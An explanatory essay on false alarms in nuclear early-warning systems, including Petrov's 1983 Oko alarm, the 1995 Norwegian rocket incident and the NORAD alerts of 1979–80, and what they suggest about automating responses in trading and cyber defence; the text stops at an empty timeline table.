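# False alarms and automated response: nuclear warning, trading halts and the lessons for cyber defence

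## How a warning becomes a response

A warning system watches for an attack or an emergency and reports it to the people or machines that have to respond. The best known are the satellites and radars that look for nuclear missiles. Similarly, trading firms run software that watches prices and buys or sells when they move, and many organisations run software that looks for intruders on their computer networks. People compare these otherwise very different fields because in each one the time for a response has shrunk towards the time a person needs to think, and sometimes far below it, which creates constant pressure to let software act by itself. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, an essay on autonomous weapons, uses the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the American stock market crash of May 2010 to warn about cyber defences that strike back automatically. Feaver and Geers are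 more cautious about the comparison in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 book chapter. They argue that nuclear and cyber attacks can both be fast and unexpected and both involve technology that few decision-makers understand, but that a cyber attack does far less damage and its victim often cannot tell who sent it.

### From detection to recall

The process from warning to response has six steps. A sensor detects something, and software classifies it as a threat or as harmless. A second source then confirms the finding, ideally one that does not share the first source's faults. A person or an automated system decides what to do, and an action follows. The last step is to recall the action, if that is possible.

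Suppose an archive full of paper has smoke detectors and sprinklers. When smoke reaches a detector, the control panel compares the reading with a preset level and classifies it as fire. Because water ruins paper, the panel waits for a heat sensor in the same room to confirm the fire before the sprinklers can come on. A heat sensor is better for this than a second smoke detector of the same make, because dust might set off both smoke detectors but would not trigger the heat sensor. Once the smoke detector and heat sensor agree, either the panel or a guard at the front desk decides whether to respond. If the decision is to respond, the siren sounds and the sprinklers come on. If there was no fire, the guard can silence the siren, let everyone back in and close the sprinkler valve, but cannot undo the water damage.

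Some systems combine the steps. An ordinary sprinkler head has a glass bulb that bursts at a certain temperature and lets the water out. This single event covers detection, classification, decision and action, without any corroboration.

American missile warning follows the same order, at least up to the decision. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction, which may since have been replaced, from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction divides the work into three roles. Detection means picking out a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means using location and direction to separate the launches that threaten American interests from the rest. Notification means passing the result to the command centres. Corroboration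 is called "dual phenomenology". Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket, and radars track the missile itself. As with smoke and heat, the two sensors rely on different physical effects.

Whether commanders can recall an attack depends on the weapon. When the first long-range missiles were arriving, analysts working on a study for the National Security Council saw the ability to call bombers back as an important advantage. They doubted that American doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the basis of a warning system alone, according to the declassified study, published by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group. A president who orders a launch today still cannot cancel it if the alarm turns out to be false, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear risks.

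### False alarms and missed attacks

A false alarm is a report of an attack or emergency that is not happening. A missed attack is a real attack that the system fails to report. For a given sensor, reducing either type of error increases the other.

Suppose a smoke alarm's readings average 20 for burnt toast and 50 for a real fire. Both sets of readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so badly burnt toast can give a higher reading than a slow fire. Someone has to choose the level *t* at which the alarm sounds. The share of toast incidents that set it off is 1 − Φ((*t* − 20)/10), and the share of fires that it misses is Φ((*t* − 50)/10), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

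| Alarm level *t* | Toast incidents that set off the alarm | Fires missed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 35 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 40 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Lowering the alarm level *t* produces more false alarms and fewer missed fires, so no choice of *t* reduces both. A better sensor would reduce both. If fires gave an average reading of 80, an alarm level of 50 would hold both error rates to about 0.1%. Corroboration from a second sensor also adds information, but if the two sensors must agree, a fire that either one misses goes unreported.

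The Strategic Command instruction treats the error rate as something operators can adjust but never bring to zero. It requires warning of an attack on North America to be "unambiguous", but for shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad it puts speed first. Hayes explains that accepting more false reports in exchange is a deliberate choice. The difference makes sense because troops mainly use the regional warnings to protect themselves, and soldiers who take shelter from a missile that never existed can come out again. The alarm threshold can sensibly be lower when the response is less disruptive and easier to reverse.

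The regional procedures also require an operator in peacetime to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one. That saves time when a real attack is most likely, but it also removes a check on mistaken reports when everyone who receives them is most ready to believe them.

### Who decides

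With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves. In the archive, the panel rings the guard, and the valve stays shut until he presses a button. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. The panel counts down thirty seconds and then opens the valve unless the guard presses an abort switch. Under full automation, the guard can neither approve the release nor stop it. The first two arrangements differ most when the guard does nothing, perhaps because he is asleep or cannot decide. The valve then stays shut under the first arrangement even if there is a fire, and opens under the second even if the alarm is false.

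Defense One's essay calls the person in the loop a "human circuit breaker", by analogy with the rules that halt trading when prices move too far. The analogy holds only if the person has some reason to doubt the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, makes such doubt less likely, and a person who approves whatever the machine shows adds little except delay.

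Predelegation gives subordinates authority in advance to act under stated conditions without a new decision from the top. American presidents gave it to some nuclear commanders in case an attack killed the president or cut communications. Feaver and Geers suggest that automated authority may be the closer parallel for cyber defence, since an attack can do its damage before any commander, however junior, has looked at the evidence.

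Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Launch under attack means firing them once the first detonations have confirmed an attack that is still under way. American officials have used the terms less strictly. According to the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave both terms the first meaning, while Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles, used launch under attack for a launch that waits for confirmation. The distinction is useful because a faulty computer can imitate a radar track much more easily than a nuclear explosion.

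None of the nuclear false alarms ended in retaliation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) documents the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, in which bomber crews started their engines and some fighters and command aircraft took off, but the response went no further. These were failures of warning. Nobody has seen an automated system retaliate on a false signal, so any claim about what one would have done in 1979 or 1983 is an inference. It may well be a good inference, because the false signals did occur, but engineers might have required more corroboration from a computer that could launch weapons than from one that only alerted people. In the trading cases the software did act, so the losses are direct evidence of what automated response can do, though trading mistakes lose money, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch could destroy cities.

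### How much time there is

A Russian land-based missile reaches the United States in less than 30 minutes. According to the National Security Archive, Cold War satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of such an attack, and the main radar network gave about 15. Radar could therefore confirm a satellite warning only after ten minutes or more. One radar system of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines off the American coast.

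Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher, estimates that launching a response takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-based ones, which leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes respectively. In that time, crews have to identify the attack, officers have to assess whether it is real, and someone has to reach the president. NTI estimates that the president then has two or three minutes, at best, to weigh the options. In 1979, President Carter's national security adviser thought the president would have three to seven.

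This deadline is partly a choice. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), it exists because the United States wants to be able to respond before an attack destroys most of its nuclear forces, their command system and perhaps the president. A country confident that enough of its missiles would survive could wait. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, took that view. According to a witness, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles so that enough survived. A critique from inside the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide on retaliation within a few minutes, but objected to a policy that would force him to.

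No single trading firm has that option, because a firm that waits loses the trade. As recently as the 1990s, people on trading floors handled most transactions. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) examined nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange from 2015, including the failed orders that ordinary market data leave out. They found that firms raced each other to the same trade about once a minute in each of the hundred largest British shares. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

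People cannot supervise anything at that speed. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in trouble, and that in many activities people need at least a second to notice a cue and act on it. They then searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for jumps that ended within 1.5 seconds, in which the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and by more than 0.8%. They found 18,520 cases, including a crash and a spike that each lasted 25 milliseconds. A human on the loop cannot use an abort switch in time to stop an event like that, and can only stop whatever comes next.

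The cause of the jumps is less certain. Johnson and colleagues attribute them to crowds of algorithms that happen to follow the same strategy. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that in at least 60% of such events a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change. The jumps are therefore good evidence of how fast a market can move, but weaker evidence that trading programs trigger one another. Larger disruptions take longer. The crash of May 2010 unfolded over several minutes, which gave traders enough time to see that something was wrong but hardly enough to find out what it was.

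Computer networks have the widest range of times. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to spread beyond the first machine they entered, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Some criminals break in and then hand the access to a second group, which carries out the extortion or theft. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the median gap between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now installs the second group's tools as it enters (Kutscher, 2026). Both companies sell protection against fast attackers, which is a reason for some caution about their headline numbers.

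In the same Mandiant investigations, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, and the median espionage intrusion for 122. This fits an objection Feaver and Geers had raised years earlier. They argued that data may travel at close to the speed of light, but a cyber operation usually moves at the speed of the people running it, through many stages at which a defender could catch them. A defence that waits for a person's approval will usually come too late against a criminal who needs 27 seconds. But when a spy has been in the network for four months, the defence has failed at the first step, detection, and letting software respond faster would not fix that.

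## The Soviet alarm of 1983 and other sensor errors

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system failed at classification, the second of the six steps. A satellite correctly detected infrared light, but a computer on the ground misclassified it as the exhaust of American missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, and newspapers later called him the man who saved the world. Analysts have a good idea of what caused the error, but they still disagree about how much depended on Petrov.

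### The satellite and the sun

The Soviet Union had a ring of radars around its borders, which could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that these radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning. The Soviet military hoped to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes with satellites, which can see a missile soon after launch.

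The satellite system, called Oko ("eye"), entered service in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. Forden and colleagues count nine satellites in it, while Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, counts seven working that September. Each circled the earth every 12 hours on an elongated orbit, between about 1,200 and 32,000 kilometres up. Once a day it reached the top of its orbit over northern Europe, from where it could see the American missile fields at the edge of the globe.

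Engineers chose this sideways, or grazing, view to avoid false alarms. A detector looking straight down has to distinguish a missile's exhaust from sunlit clouds and ground, while one looking from the side soon sees the missile above the earth's edge, against black space. Sunlight reflected off the ground or low clouds also has to cross a long stretch of the lower atmosphere to reach the satellite, and the water vapour and carbon dioxide there absorb the infrared wavelengths that a missile's exhaust emits most strongly. Forden and colleagues believe that the satellites carried filters for a narrow band around 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, at which the earth looks fairly dark and a missile looks bright.

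At the shorter wavelength, the same air also hides the missile until it has climbed to 10 to 15 kilometres, and at the longer one until it reaches 30 to 40 kilometres, so the satellite misses roughly the first minute of flight. The designers had accepted slower detection in exchange for fewer false alarms.

On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was monitoring for launches. According to Forden and colleagues, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, lay directly between the satellite and the sun when the siren sounded in the Soviet control room. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so only a little reaches any one observer. Close to the autumn equinox, however, this alignment could make high clouds over Montana act like mirrors and send many times more light towards the detector. High clouds also lie above most of the air that would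 otherwise absorb the light. The viewing angle meant to keep sunlight out briefly let a great deal in, and as more clouds reflected the sun, the computer counted more launches.

This reconstruction assumes the clouds were present, and Forden and colleagues call their account a "guess". It has some support from a high-level Soviet commission, which reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting conditions. However, the British research institute Chatham House writes that Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and that they matched the first warning. A reflection that depends on one satellite's position should not have appeared in the data from the others, so either this detail or the reconstruction is incomplete.

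### What Petrov knew and did

Petrov was in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow that received the satellites' data. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) retells the scene from *The Dead Hand*, by the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov. Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer rated the warning highly reliable. The system then reported more launches, five in all, and the message changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

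An algorithm classified the signal, and the system sent the alarm to the headquarters of the early-warning army without needing anyone's approval. Podvig thinks it then reached the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military command. Petrov's task was to tell headquarters whether to believe the alarm.

Petrov knew the system unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software. He worked regular shifts in the bunker to stay familiar with how it behaved in use. When the alarm came, his crew checked the equipment and programs and found no malfunction. The operators also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors and saw nothing that confirmed a launch. Chatham House attributes the lack of a visual check to poor weather, in which case the picture would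 be inconclusive. The picture came from the same satellite as the alarm, so it could not have exposed a faulty sensor. But it let the crew check the software's classification, and the commission later found the error in the software.

Petrov's other reasons for doubt came from outside the data. Officers had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles made no sense as a first strike because they would leave almost the whole Soviet arsenal able to retaliate. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year. He also knew that the system was new and produced false alarms. Even the reliability rating made him suspicious, because he did not think the system could technically reach the highest grade in those conditions. He was still not certain, and later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

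He also mentioned that ground radar showed nothing, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. The radars could detect a missile only in about the last 15 minutes of its flight, so they would have shown nothing at first in a real attack too. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Petrov judged the alarm false less than five minutes after it began, when radar could not yet distinguish an attack from a false alarm. The absence of missiles on radar became informative only later. Podvig told Washington Monthly that radar warning comes too late to be a useful check on the satellites. The magazine's writer objected that radar did provide that check in 1983, but it did so only after Petrov had made up his mind.

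Petrov then picked up the phone and reported a false alarm. Many accounts get this wrong. In WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), Jeffrey Lewis says that protocol required Petrov to report the launches up the chain of command, and implies that nuclear war would have followed if he had. In *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, Sweeney (2022) writes that Petrov decided not to notify his superiors at all, and even Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". But the computer had already sent his superiors its alarm, so if Petrov had said nothing, they would have had a warning of five missiles and no human assessment to set against it.

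He commanded the watch at one centre, several levels below the people who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and could neither order nor veto a launch.

After the call, Petrov could only wait. According to Sweeney, he did not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have hit. His commander, Yuri Votintsev, praised him at first. Then investigators questioned him for failing to record events as they happened, and he received a reprimand for errors in the logbook. Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat. He said in 2004 that if the army had decorated him, others would have had to take the blame for the system, including the eminent scientists who had designed it. The incident stayed secret until Votintsev described it in the early 1990s.

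### What he prevented

Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told that an attack was under way and had only minutes to decide. He also thought Petrov was unusual for someone in that post. Chatham House reports Blair's view that Petrov had not learned to respond to warnings by ticking boxes and accepting the computer's assessment as final. Petrov likewise remained convinced thirty years later that any of his fellow officers would have reported the alarm as a real attack.

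The best evidence for Blair's argument is the mood in Moscow. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss American preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). The search for such signs became known as Operation RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". By 1983 Andropov led the country. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought him probably the only general secretary of his time who believed that an attack could come without warning at any moment. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, apparently because commanders took it for an American spy plane. All 269 people on board died. The shootdown is a useful comparison because the same armed forces acted on a mistaken identification in the same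 month as the false alarm.

Even these documents contain some evidence on the other side. Andropov also told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". And we cannot infer from Soviet leaders' fear of an attack what they would have done on hearing an alarm from a new satellite system.

Podvig thinks people have exaggerated the danger. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. He argues that the alarm would have had to pass through at least three levels of assessment above Petrov's centre before reaching the political leadership: the headquarters of the early-warning army, the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. He says false alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, so its officers had reason to doubt this one whatever Petrov told them.

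Podvig also argues that Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership first had to issue what he calls a preliminary command, which opened the communication channels for a launch order. On a serious alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff would have set up a conference call, probably with the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would have sent the preliminary command and then waited for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. They would have decided whether to launch only after that. Because the preliminary command did not itself launch any missiles, they could have issued it on fairly weak evidence.

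This procedure grew out of a dispute in the late 1960s, when rival Soviet missile designers argued so fiercely over strategy that people called the dispute the "small civil war". A government commission recommended that the country absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, a posture known as a deep second strike. The planners also considered launch on warning but rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so the Soviet Union could wait. Launch on warning was also unattractive because the Soviet Union had no radars far forward of its own territory, so a leader who wanted radar to confirm a satellite warning would have had almost no time left to decide.

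In the early 1980s the Soviet military began moving towards launch under attack. It strengthened its silos so that a missile could still launch after a warhead had hit a neighbouring silo. That shortened the wait, but the procedure still required detonations before a launch order. No warhead was on its way in September 1983, so there would have been no detonations and the alarm would have ended within the hour.

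Podvig also points to two earlier false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official and ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system treated the path of an American missile, which operators used for calibration, as a real attack. Nobody started the retaliation procedure in either case.

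In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Officers at all but one of them recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it. The one centre that obeyed shows that officers with the same message and the same training do not all react alike.

Podvig's case is weakened by having much better evidence about the procedure than about that night. He says that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are "virtually nonexistent" and that most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He writes that no evidence shows the General Staff considering action on the alarm, but with the archives closed, little evidence would be expected either way. The people in charge could also have departed from the procedure, and Podvig accepts that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on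 warning alone. The KGB's instructions for Operation RYaN mentioned gaining time for "retaliatory measures", which the National Security Archive's editors interpret as a pre-emptive strike. If they are right, at least some Soviet officials were thinking about firing before any American warhead had landed.

Podvig's view seems to have shifted. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol wrote that it was unclear who had authority to launch in 1983, and called the incident "all but disastrous". His later work covers launch authority in more detail, which is a reason to give it more weight.

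On balance, Podvig has the stronger argument about a nuclear launch. Blair's prediction requires frightened leaders to discard a procedure meant to spare them a decision in minutes, over five missiles that could not have disarmed them. A preliminary command is more plausible, and it would have been serious because it would have made launch orders physically possible and given conditional launch authority to a reserve command post, part of the arrangements around the backup system called Perimeter. Fewer safeguards would then have remained against any further error during the wait. Within minutes, Petrov's report made a preliminary command less likely, whereas the procedure relied on enough time passing without an explosion.

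Soviet records might show whether anyone told Andropov about the alarm that night, how the duty officers at the General Staff interpreted it and whether anyone proposed a preliminary command. Petrov's recollections suggest that the General Staff was calling him for more information. If so, his answer mattered to someone near the top. Podvig still praises Petrov's decision. The system's designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the data, so it took courage for a lieutenant colonel to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong.

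### A second viewing angle

According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently responded the next year by dedicating one satellite over the eastern Atlantic to backing up the others. This satellite was in geostationary orbit, which kept it above the same spot on the earth, and it saw the American missile fields from a very different direction. Sunlight that bounced off a cloud into one satellite would miss the other, so at least one of them always had a view free of reflections. Engineers also rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

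The second angle is a good check against reflections, but not against every error. Both satellites detected infrared light, so they could share a weakness in the detectors or the software that processed their data.

The remedy also needed money. Forden and colleagues found that by 2000 most of the satellites in elongated orbits had failed or were drifting, and the rest could watch for no more than 17 hours a day. Only one geostationary warning satellite was still working. The researchers warned that Russian leaders could no longer use the satellites to reassure themselves that no attack was happening. Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) was somewhat less pessimistic and judged that the system still appeared able to detect a massive attack. A decayed system may miss an attack, but it also makes false alarms harder to dismiss, because there is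 no second source to contradict them.

### The moon and a research rocket

The American warning system had produced a similar false alarm on 5 October 1960, when a radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a large Soviet missile attack. Sweeney recounts the episode, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. As in 1983, the sensor picked up a real signal from a real object, but the system misinterpreted it.

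In principle, the radar at Thule should have been able to distinguish the moon from a missile by its distance, which a radar measures by timing the echo. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, while one from a missile 5,000 kilometres away takes about three hundredths of a second. But if a radar sends out a new pulse before the old echo has come back, the late echo from a distant object can look like a quick one from a nearby object. This may or may not have been the exact fault at Thule, but a designer who thought only about missiles could easily have overlooked the moon.

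There was also a political reason for doubt. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, so an attack on the United States that week would have been strange. This resembles Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles. In both cases the data were consistent with an attack, but one that no sensible enemy would launch.

The third case is harder to classify as an error, because the rocket was real. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It rose to about 1,500 kilometres, and a Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, near the Norwegian border, detected it.

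Forden and colleagues reconstructed why the radar would have identified the rocket as a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry. The first two of the rocket's four stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third burned out below the radar's horizon but coasted up into view, trailing the rocket at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage then climbed at the speed and height of a Trident during its second stage, and the rocket dropped its nosecone at a similar point. The researchers consider it nearly certain that this pattern would have triggered an alarm in Russian computers.

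The rocket was alone and heading away from Russia, but it could still seem threatening because its path crossed the route that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow. A Trident there could have set off nuclear explosions at high altitude to blind the Russian radars before the main attack arrived. Forden and colleagues estimate that Trident missiles from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radar first detected them.

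In this case, Russia had a useful second source from the start. Its satellites were watching the American missile fields and showed no launches, which made it unlikely that the rocket was preparing the way for a larger attack from those fields. The check was incomplete because the satellites did not cover the oceans, where the Tridents were. That may be why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for around ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert.

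Norway had sent a letter that could have prevented the alarm. On 21 December 1994 its foreign ministry wrote to neighbouring countries, including Russia, that it would launch a research rocket between 15 January and 10 February, and gave the launch site and the areas where parts of the rocket would fall. The radar operators apparently never received the message. Chatham House reports two explanations, an error at the Russian foreign ministry and a letter lost in the post. The rocket was also much larger than those Norway had launched before, so the operators' experience with earlier launches was less helpful. Norway later changed the way it sends such notices.

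How close Russia came to a launch is much less certain than popular accounts suggest. The day after the alarm, President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his Cheget, the briefcase terminal through which Russian leaders authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Many writers have repeated this as the first time a leader activated the briefcase in earnest. Podvig doubts that it happened. No well-informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and a message from Blair to Podvig gives some evidence that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the day after the launch. The Russian news agency Interfax initially claimed that missile defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in the area, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

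The dispute is partly about what counts as a successful response. According to Podvig (2004), in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, the alarm seems to have gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless. The Russian military took this as proof that the system worked, because it stopped the alarm in time. Critics thought an alarm over a research rocket had come far too close to the top. Both can be right, because good assessment can stop an alarm that better communication would have prevented. Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase, the most he and his commanders could have done under the normal procedure was issue the preliminary command, and there is no account of them doing so that day.

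## False data inside the American warning network, 1979 and 1980

In November 1979 and June 1980, American satellites and radars detected nothing that looked like an attack, unlike the sensors in the alarms of 1960, 1983 and 1995. The false data came from inside the network, from a software test in 1979 and apparently from a failing chip in 1980. Officers could therefore check each warning against the sensors, which they soon did.

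### The network and its conference calls

The centre of the network was a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It belonged to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. Its computers collected data from the satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon centre's backup at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

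*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated the 1980 alarms, describes two routes by which data reached these posts. The satellites and the coastal Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, sent their data straight to all four. The other radars, including the northern ones that tracked long-range missiles, reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and passed on the results. For a submarine attack, an officer at Strategic Air Command could therefore compare two displays, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD. For a land-based missile, he received radar data only after NORAD had analysed them.

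When the data were threatening or unclear, the command posts held a conference call, which could go through three levels. In a missile display conference, the duty officers compared their screens and NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. These conferences were routine, and well over a thousand took place each year. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started early measures to protect the forces, including preparing command aircraft to take off. A missile attack conference added the president, but none had been convened as of October 1980.

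Officers did not always follow these steps exactly. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. A radar on the West Coast had reported a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer should technically have started a different call, code-named NUCFLASH, which would have included Brzezinski and the defence secretary, Harold Brown. The officers considered this but instead put Odom into a threat assessment conference. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four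 or five minutes that seemed to remain.

### A test reaches the live screens

Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relayed to the White House Brown's explanation that a simulated attack, part of a test, had reached the live warning display. The computers then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the missiles were false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

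Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also had data directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Brown wrote that the conference had conclusively judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

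Meanwhile, NORAD had sent up ten fighters, from three bases in the United States and Canada according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747 from which he could direct a nuclear war, also took off from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. Neither Carter nor Brown was on board, so in a real attack the take-off would have saved the aircraft but not the president. Brown told Carter that the alarm had exposed mistakes, and that officials were reviewing the rules for launching the fighters and the command post.

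Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces also went on alert. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went to a higher state of alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's account is probably the better one because, although he wanted to reassure the president, he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event and had access to the commands' own reports.

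Sources disagree about how long NORAD believed the warning. In a set of documents published in 2020, the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. That contradicts both Brown's figure of six minutes and what NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart in December 1979, that they had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the start. If the Archive's account is right, the command responsible for judging the warning was among the last to recognise it as false, and Brown gave too little credit to the direct lines from the sensors to the other command posts.

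The simulated attack that caused the alarm came from software that was testing NORAD's new computer system, 427M, and was "inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. The usual explanation, which newspapers reported after Pentagon briefings and Wright repeated in 2015, is that a technician put a training tape into a NORAD computer by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. The head of NORAD later wrote that he was not sure whether a person, the computer or both had been at fault, and acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

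The difference affects the remedy. If one technician picked up the wrong tape, better labels and training might have been enough. But NORAD was testing software on the system that also gave the country its missile warnings, so a mistake in a test could reach the real screens. NORAD officials had noticed this danger before the alarm and recommended a separate, isolated computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for "lack of funds". After the alarm, the Air Force paid $16 million for an offsite test centre. Brown told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without notice had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence, although nobody could explain the fault.

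The alarm also caused a quarrel with Moscow. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter on 14 November that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's leaders about it at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign and proposed a sharp reply. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev had a point. In a memo to the secretary of state, released by the State Department (1979), he asked whether Americans would not be concerned if a Soviet false alarm sent up a dozen planes. He added that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

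Odom's side won, and the American reply of 4 December called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that the forces were under reliable control. It did not answer Brezhnev's complaint that there should be no errors in such matters.

### Twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. This avoided the need for a second kind of message and tested the same circuits that a real warning would use, but it also meant that a single wrong digit could turn a test into a report of an attack.

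In the spring of 1980, a device that prepared these messages for transmission began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. A count of 000 could become 002, 200 or 220. The errors were random, so different command posts received different numbers. NORAD's own display got its data by another route and stayed clear. The people in Cheyenne Mountain could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

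The fault first appeared on 28 May. Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), records that Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and that the screen in Maryland showed 9,000 at nearly the same time. The numbers disappeared before anyone acted on them, and NORAD began looking for the cause.

The fault returned on 3 June and lasted much longer. Podvig has reconstructed the alarm on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, from Brown's memo, a NORAD chronology and the senators' report. It happened in the early morning, Washington time.

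| Time | Event |
|---|---|
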